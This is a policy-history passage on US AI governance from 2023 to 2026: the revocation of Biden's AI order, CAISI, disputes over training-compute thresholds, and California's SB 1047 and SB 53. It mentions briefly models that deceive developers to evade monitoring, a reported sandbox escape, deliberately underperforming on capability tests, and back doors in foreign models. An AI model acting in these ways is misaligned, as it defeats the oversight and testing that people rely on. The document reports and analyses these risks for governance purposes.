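These proposals deal mainly with known threats and flaws. The plan did not restore the yearly sector assessments, which were meant to identify the worst dangers in advance. In the copy kept by AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws and policies, the plan describes critical sectors such as health care as "especially slow to adopt" AI. It treats this slowness as an obstacle to overcome, partly through national standards for AI in health care, energy and agriculture. The Treasury's interviews suggest that some of the slowness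 was reasonable, since firms doubted that their controls were ready for generative AI.

The work begun under Biden's order has continued most clearly in finance. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* announced a shared vocabulary for AI and a version of NIST's framework for financial firms, both of which the 2024 report had recommended. The Treasury presented them as part of Trump's plan. The idea of a sharing centre also closely resembles part of a 2026 executive order, which, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, called for a voluntary clearinghouse for software fixes and easier access to frontier models for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities.

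## January 2025: the US order is revoked

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's order, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party included the promise in the platform it adopted on 15 July 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which is mostly a list of revocations that took effect immediately. A follow-up order from March, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), gives the total as 78 orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order is item (ggg) in the January list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The January order's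 opening section justifies the revocations with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and inflation, and does not mention AI.

On 23 January, Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In section 5, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to be an obstacle to American "global AI dominance", or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, officials had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Trump did not say which existing policies he considered barriers (Fortune, 2025), and he did not require the reviewers to publish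 their findings.

The first order, Executive Order 14148, revoked Biden's order, though some later accounts credit the second. The White House named Executive Order 14148 as the source of the revocation in a letter to Congress on 17 March 2025. So does the note in the US Code, as reprinted by CounselStack, a legal research site. The operative sections of the second order revoke nothing, and they refer to Biden's order as already "revoked". But the OECD (2026) credits the second order in its database of AI policies, and gives it the date of the first. Trump made the same mistake in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It is an easy mistake to make, because the introduction to the second order mentions revoking "certain existing AI policies". The sequence matters because Trump ended the reporting duty before he asked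 officials to review what it had produced.

### What a revocation undoes

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Once a president revokes it, agencies no longer have to follow it, but they keep the powers Congress gave them. Both of Trump's orders contain a clause preserving those powers. What happened to each product of Biden's order therefore depended on what else supported it.

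The developers' reporting duty ended with Biden's order because nothing else required the Commerce Department to demand continuing reports. BIS kept its older survey power but no longer had to use it. Neither of Trump's orders required BIS to destroy the answers it had collected in 2024.

A proposed rule is not binding until the agency finalizes it, so companies had never had to file the quarterly reports. If BIS had finalized the rule before the revocation, they would have had to keep reporting until BIS repealed it or exempted them. Defense One (2024) lists one early product of Biden's order that was finalized, a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI. That rule rests on a statute, and the revocation did not repeal it.

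The proposed rule for cloud providers lost half of its legal basis. Emergency economic powers belong to the president, and the Commerce Department can use them only as far as a president delegates them. Biden had delegated them for reports on foreign customers' training runs, and that delegation ended with his order. The plan to check customers' identities came from an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, and left in place when he returned. The emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, also continued, as the White House told Congress in its March letter.

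NIST's guidelines were voluntary, so companies could go on using or ignoring them. Federal agencies, however, had to follow two memoranda from the White House budget office, one on using AI and one on buying it, which stayed in force until the office changed them. Trump gave the office 60 days to make any revisions his policy required. *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, credits the office with "reducing onerous rules".

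The AI Safety Institute had made its testing agreements directly with Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither of Trump's orders mentioned those agreements. But they were not legally binding, so either side could have withdrawn at any time.

| Product of the 2023 order | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on training, weights, tests and clusters | Lapsed | Only the order required them |
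| Planned reports on foreign cloud customers' training runs | Lapsed | The delegation of emergency powers ended |
| Yearly AI risk assessments for infrastructure sectors | Requirement lapsed | Only the order required agencies to assess AI separately |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Never took effect | BIS kept its survey power but lost the instruction to use it |
| NIST's profile of generative AI risks | Survived | It was voluntary and needed no order behind it |
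| Rule on AI in health programmes | Survived the revocation | It rests on a statute |
| Memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Survived, then changed | The budget office had to revise them |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Survived the revocation | They depended on the parties |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed in June 2025 | The Commerce Department kept it within NIST |

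### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a statement from the Department of Commerce (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This description was odd because the institute had published voluntary guidance and tested models with their developers' consent.

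The center would still write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported that testing and guidance would continue. But the center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the statement's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had covered these risks as well as models that escape human control through deception, which the statement leaves out. The center's new tasks included comparing American models with those of adversaries, looking for hidden back doors in foreign systems, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

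Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competitiveness. *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* describes a narrower shift, from safety in general to national security. This reading fits the list of tasks better, since an office focused only on speed would have little reason to test whether models could help someone make biological weapons. Carvao's worry about accountability is still fair, because the center became both industry's main point of contact in the government and the tester of its models, and it relied on the same companies for access. The old institute had also depended on their goodwill, but only the new center was given the job of defending them against foreign regulators.

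### The argument over burden

The most common argument for revocation was that the order burdened innovation. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME in a July 2024 statement that the order led to "new, complex burdens on small businesses". The investor Ben Horowitz had already attacked efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D". Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

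The available figures don't support this claim for the reporting duty. At an assumed $300 an hour, BIS's average of 333 hours a year comes to about $100,000 for each of at most 15 companies. That is 0.1% of the cost of a $100 million training run, or 1% if the work took ten times as long. Hardly any small business could pay for such a run, so almost none would have had anything to file.

The complaint about small firms did have some merit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's threshold for these models was a thousand times lower, so a training run that crossed it might cost only about $100,000. If a small biotechnology company also spent 333 hours on its reports, the paperwork would cost as much as the training. However, BIS had left these models to a separate survey and could have asked their developers for less.

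Szabo may also have had other parts of the order in mind, such as those on discrimination and federal purchasing, which BIS's estimates don't cover. The platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" only makes sense if it refers to those parts, because section 4.2(a) was about clusters, weights and weapons. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, told TIME it should worry every American if Trump's campaign considered national security safeguards "radical liberal ideas".

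The Action Plan objects that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection concerns rules that might have followed, so figures for the existing reporting duty cannot refute it. It has some basis, since Belfield, who supports regulation, has sketched such a path from notices to approval. But a president who opposes licensing can keep the notices without introducing it.

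Vance also warned that large companies may ask for safety rules to hold back smaller rivals. That is a good reason to be suspicious of licences, which big companies can more easily afford. It is a weaker argument against this duty, which fell mostly on the biggest companies and exempted most of their smaller competitors.

### China, overreach and speculative risks

The argument about China is that the country with the strongest AI will gain a lasting economic and military advantage, and that the United States could lose its lead if regulation slows American developers but not Chinese ones. The Action Plan compares this contest to the space race. The argument's weak point is the assumption that reporting causes delay, because the reporting duty involved no waiting period. The reports also covered protection against theft, which could have helped prevent China from obtaining American models.

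Opponents of repeal also cited public opinion. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" over racing for extremely powerful AI. The poll offered a choice between caution and maximum speed, so it is weak evidence of whether voters wanted this reporting duty, and it is no evidence of how the duty would have affected competition with China.

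Adam Thierer, a fellow at R Street Institute, raised a separate objection about the president's authority. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he says the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". This was the strongest part of the case for revocation. It did not depend on the number of hours or firms, and there was real doubt about whether the Defense Production Act fit AI safety. The easy repeal also supports Thierer's point, since a new president removed the duty after less than 15 months with one line in a list. His objection is to the method, though, and Congress could have met it by passing the same duty as a statute. Fields-Meyer also wanted legislation, because it would make AI policy more stable. Congress had more than 80 AI bills before it in July 2024, but TIME expected few or none to become law soon.

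Supporters of revocation also thought officials worried too much about dangers nobody had yet seen. In Paris, Vance said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic account, also quotes his assurance that not all safety concerns would "go out the window". Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" expresses a similar view. But people have to look for a risk before they can demonstrate it, and red-team tests are one of the main ways to do that. Uncertainty about the dangers is a reason to be careful about banning or delaying models, but a much weaker reason to stop collecting test results.

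### What the government lost

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TIME that scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero". That was too strong for federal AI policy as a whole, because many of the order's products survived, but it was closer to the truth for training notifications, which nothing replaced. TIME noted that most leading companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety test information with governments, so the loss might not be felt immediately. That promise could partly replace the red-team reports, but not the duty to report planned training runs and large clusters, and companies could drop it because it was not a legal obligation.

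The value of this information is hard to judge. Critics of the revocation cannot point to a danger that the reports revealed, because the survey answers stayed confidential, and supporters cannot point to a model that the reports delayed. The reports cost so little that even a modest chance of an early warning would have justified keeping them, provided that someone in government was able to read them.

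### What the Action Plan kept

The Action Plan did not bring back the reports, but it kept the idea that the government should examine frontier models. It justified this partly with the argument about competition, reasoning that because American developers are ahead, the risks in their models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have later. The introduction also called for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

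The copy of the plan held by AGORA gives CAISI the leading role. CAISI was to test frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It was also to examine foreign models for back doors and other malicious behaviour, and check whether Chinese ones repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan recommends hiring leading AI researchers for this work and keeping the tests up to date. It also proposes research on how models work and how to control them, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This partly addresses the danger of losing control of AI, which Lutnick's statement had left out.

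| What officials might learn | Under the 2023 order | Under the 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| An American company plans a large training run | The company had to report it | No provision |
| Where large clusters are | The owner had to report them | No provision |
| How a company protects its weights | The company had to describe it | Agencies work with developers to prevent theft |
| What the model can do | The company had to hand over its red-team results | CAISI tests models with the developer's cooperation |
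| What foreign developers are building | Cloud providers were to report large runs by foreign customers | Intelligence agencies collect and share information |

The plan was in one respect more ambitious than the order, because tests by government staff can be better evidence than a company's own account. However, CAISI could test only what a developer chose to show it, and without training notifications it might not know about a new model it could ask to test. The plan also set no limit on acceptable risk and did not specify what should happen after a bad result.

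All of these were recommendations to agencies. In January 2026 a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, one of the plan's three signatories. According to the hearing charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), members wanted to prepare to renew the National AI Initiative Act, a 2020 law on federal AI research. By that summer the administration had resumed reviewing models before release, again through voluntary arrangements.

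## 2024–2025: the dispute over training compute as a measure of risk

Biden's order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union chose 10^25 FLOP for its strictest duties. From 2024, researchers argued about whether governments could use training compute to identify which models to examine. The argument continued after Trump revoked the order, because the EU and later several US states put compute thresholds into law.

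### Why lawmakers chose compute

A duty that starts before training needs a criterion that can be applied by then. Compute qualifies because developers already have to estimate it to reserve chips and set a budget. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the measure in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds* and list its other advantages. Compute is a single number that takes little effort to calculate. A cloud provider can check it against records of chips and hours without seeing the training data or the model's design. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. At an optimistic $1.80 an hour for a leading chip, they estimate that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

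Compute is more loosely connected with danger. More compute lowers a model's average prediction error in a regular pattern known as a scaling law. Lower error usually makes the model better at practical tasks, and a more able model can usually do more harm. None of these three links is exact. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with harm, the correlation between compute and harm would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

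They therefore recommend using training compute only as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. A developer whose model proved harmless could drop the extra precautions. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying the ecological risk in depth. Biden's order broadly fitted this design, since developers that crossed its threshold only had to file reports.

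False alarms from a compute threshold are tolerable, because they mean only some paperwork and testing for a well-funded company. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because a model below the threshold gets no scrutiny.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

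These examples compare parameters, not compute, so they prove less than they seem to. By the formula 6 × N × D, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 176 billion parameters on about 680 billion tokens. A small model can therefore beat a large one partly because its developer trained it for longer, and a compute threshold would count that extra training. But Hooker also credits cleaner data and better training methods, which improve a model without adding to its training compute.

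Hooker's second argument is that training compute does not reliably predict a model's abilities. Scaling laws are often based on fewer than 100 models, and they predict average error better than particular skills. Performance at writing code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but some other abilities have developed erratically. Officials therefore have little basis for saying that danger begins at 10^26 operations rather than 10^25, and Hooker finds no justification for either figure in the policies that use them.

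One biological model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the order's lower threshold for such models sixfold without any clear increase in danger. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biological models, since specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on data quality.

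Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold. Their reply answers the objection that thresholds catch harmless models, but not the objection that they miss dangerous ones. On the second objection, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, even if some small models beat some larger ones. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but it is now much less certain.

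### A fixed line and better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months, according to the Longterm Wiki, which cites Epoch AI, so the compute needed for a given ability halves in that time. Meanwhile the largest runs have grown, by about four times a year according to Heim and Koessler. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today, which is also the size of the largest run, and that a law sets its threshold there:

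| Years later | Compute for that ability if efficiency doubles yearly | If it doubles every six months | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After one year, a developer can build the dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. After three years, the largest model uses 64 times the threshold, so the law also covers many models that are weak by current standards. Officials would have to lower the threshold to continue to cover models with the dangerous ability, but raise it to keep the number of covered models manageable.

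The table probably overstates how quickly small developers catch up. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A method that saves a lot of compute at 10^25 FLOP may save very little at 10^20.

Large developers' models can also fall below the threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed many recent gains to algorithms and said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that his figure includes post-training. Because he said only "most", Anthropic's largest models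 may have used more.

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible, though the claim about efficiency also makes the company look good. Others have wanted to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26.

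### Compute that the threshold does not count

OpenAI's o1 (late 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) drew attention to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Longer chains take more inference compute, the operations a model performs when someone uses it. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens and 10^16 to write 50,000. The longer attempt may solve a much harder problem, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

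Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run, including fine-tuning and better ways of using the model, can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. They suggest that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for such future improvements.

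*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference compute threatens the whole approach of measuring risk by training compute. It also says that a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it without substantial further research. Adding inference to the compute total used in law would not be a simple fix, because the total would then depend on how people used the model, which a developer cannot know before training.

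R1's total training compute also depends on whether the compute for V3 counts, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, an existing model. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training because, in the large models they knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. That advice is harder to defend for models that undergo long reinforcement learning. The European Commission's broader count avoids the problem but requires more record-keeping.

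A developer can also stay below the threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes this way to avoid the 10^25 threshold, but adds that the EU can also classify a model by its measured abilities. If one company trains both models, the larger one should trigger the duty anyway. The loophole is bigger when the larger model belongs to a different company, or when several developers train an open model in turn and none of them knows the total compute.

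A company can also divide its training among several sites. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required data centres to check the identity only of customers renting enough compute to train a covered model. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that decentralised training undermines such rules. If ten providers each supply a tenth of a run of 10^26 operations, each sees only 10^25. The developer still knows the total and would have to report it, so splitting the run weakens the data centres' checks more than the developer's duty to report.

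*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends closing legal loopholes in compute thresholds rather than abandoning the thresholds, because compute is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

### How many models cross the lines

Compute thresholds would also become unworkable if they covered more models than officials could examine. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total supply of AI compute, assumed that developers would spend 30 to 40% of it on training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets, are cumulative:

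| Models trained with more than | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its forecast for the start of 2030 is more than 200.

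By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25, already within the range that Kumar and Manning gave for the end of that year. The forecasts for 10^26 may be too high, because Epoch AI had found only two such models and Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26. One of the two, Claude Opus 4, is doubtful, since Epoch AI labels its estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. This evidence is not a full count for 2026, because companies keep most of the figures secret.

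Companies are reluctant to attempt much larger training runs because these tie up chips needed for other work. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs that OpenAI was thought to have. The company would probably have had to commit about half its chips for three months, while also needing chips to serve customers and run experiments.

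A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect that 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028 will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model. Hooker prefers to select the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Either rule would keep the workload predictable. But a developer planning a training run might not know whether the rule would cover it, because that would depend on rivals' secret plans. The number of models selected would also stay about the same however dangerous models became.

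### Other ways to draw the line

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice on governing AI. Their June 2025 report (Bommasani et al.) concluded that thresholds based on training compute "should not be used alone". It cited rapid gains in efficiency and the shift towards inference compute, and noted that compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. If lawmakers used compute at all, the group thought it might work best as an easy first screen, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position. The group also wanted officials to be able to replace compute with another measure, as well as change the threshold.

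Capability tests come closer than compute to what officials want to know, but nobody can run them before training, experts disagree about which ones to trust, and a developer could deliberately make a model score badly to avoid a duty. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using them after an initial filter based on compute. The number of users indicates how many people a faulty model could affect, and the EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar threshold of 45 million monthly users to online platforms. But the number of users is unknown until release, and a threshold based on it would miss a model that only the developer's employees use. For open models, even the developer may not know how many users there are.

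Thresholds based on revenue or staff numbers are easier to check and protect small businesses. But Bommasani and colleagues advised against general tests of company size, because DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential model, and because a revenue test alone could cover a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Combining revenue with compute, as California did in SB 53, avoids covering such firms but can still miss small companies that build influential models.

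Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate AI companies instead of individual models. They suggested a company's spending on AI research and development as one trigger. The law would still apply to a company that spent heavily, even if its training runs were efficient. Duties on the company could cover its security, its internal use of models and its research as a whole, so officials would not have to decide whether each new version was a separate model.

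The California group's objection applies less to this proposal, because spending on AI research is a better indication of what a company is building than its total revenue is. The proposal would still miss a company that spends little and distils a rival's model. Companies would also have some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research, much as they now do in counting compute.

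### Checking the number

Developers rarely publish their training compute because rivals could learn from it. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) urges them to release the figure for every model, which they could do immediately. Publication would help researchers judge where to set a threshold, but it would not prove that the figures were right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU, the UK nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies left to decide whether a law covers them may act as if it does not, as nearly all did under an earlier New York AI rule.

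Cloud providers' billing records are the easiest check, because they already exist. Suppose a record shows that a developer rented 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at full speed, but only about 6 × 10^25 at 40% of that speed. An auditor could rule out a much larger run but could not tell whether this one crossed 10^26. The record would not show how much of the time was spent on experiments. Companies that own their data centres have no such bills.

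Software can try to recognise training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. In tests on ten kinds of model, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to hide its training. When large training runs are rare, most of the jobs the software flags can be false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly, it flags 9 or 10 of those runs and about 50 other jobs. Power meters alone are less specific, since a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as a training run.

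Belfield describes a way to look for unreported training runs without reading anyone's data. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. Inspectors could then visit the site and compare its equipment with its usage reports.

Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

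All these checks become harder as the amount of compute that matters for risk falls. A cluster a tenth the size of the reporting threshold in Biden's order could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month at 40% of peak speed, so inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

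## 2024–2026: state laws in California, New York and Illinois

While Biden's reporting duty was still in force, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It went to Governor Gavin Newsom at the end of August 2024, and he vetoed it on 29 September. Laws since enacted in California, New York and Illinois keep some of its provisions but omit most of the duties that would have applied before training.

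### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to:

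- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded attackers;
- be able to shut down the training promptly, along with every copy it controlled;
- write a safety and security protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown;
- publish the protocol with redactions and send a copy to the state attorney general, who could demand the full text.

Submitting the protocol would have been close to a training notification. The developer would not have had to state the size or dates of the run, but the attorney general could have inferred from a company's first protocol that it was about to train a covered model.

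After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance. Biden's order had left decisions about release and internal use to the developer. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and operators of large clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

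The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a training run with $100 million in compute costs, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### The argument and the veto

Wiener argued that lawmakers usually wait until a technology has done harm and then regret waiting. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, called it the country's "most promising opportunity" for guardrails in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). CalChamber, the state's chamber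 of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

A written protocol and a yearly audit would have cost little compared with a $100 million training run. The legal burden would have been heavier, because a developer would have had to decide whether a risk was "unreasonable" and defend that decision in court if something went wrong. The developer would have had little guidance in September 2024, because NIST's advice on misuse was still a first draft.

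Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". This was a fair criticism of the drafting. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million minimum cost, so it could never have extended the bill to cheaper models. On its own, though, the objection supports a broader law rather than no law.

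He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". That reasoning suits rules on hiring software or medical devices better than this bill. The same general-purpose model can draft emails for one customer and answer another's questions about pathogens, so a developer cannot limit the danger by considering only the low-risk use.

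Newsom rejected the sweeping objections that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in solving it. He wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help. Their report appeared in June 2025.

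### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, exactly one year after vetoing the first, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability, audits or checks on customers of computing clusters, and it does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

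AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for each level, the use of outside testers, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

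The state does not set the capability levels or decide which safeguards are adequate. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels. SB 53 permits this as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons, which at least lets outsiders see and criticise the change.

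When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

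A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model while only employees have access to it, which addresses part of the gap that Kwon and Casper described. But a quarterly summary could arrive well after employees start using the model, and it need not mention a training run that is still under way.

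Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
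- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to those who use it. SB 1047 would have covered all employees and many contractors. Under SB 53, an engineer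 outside the safety team must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to large developers, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't.

### What developers have filed

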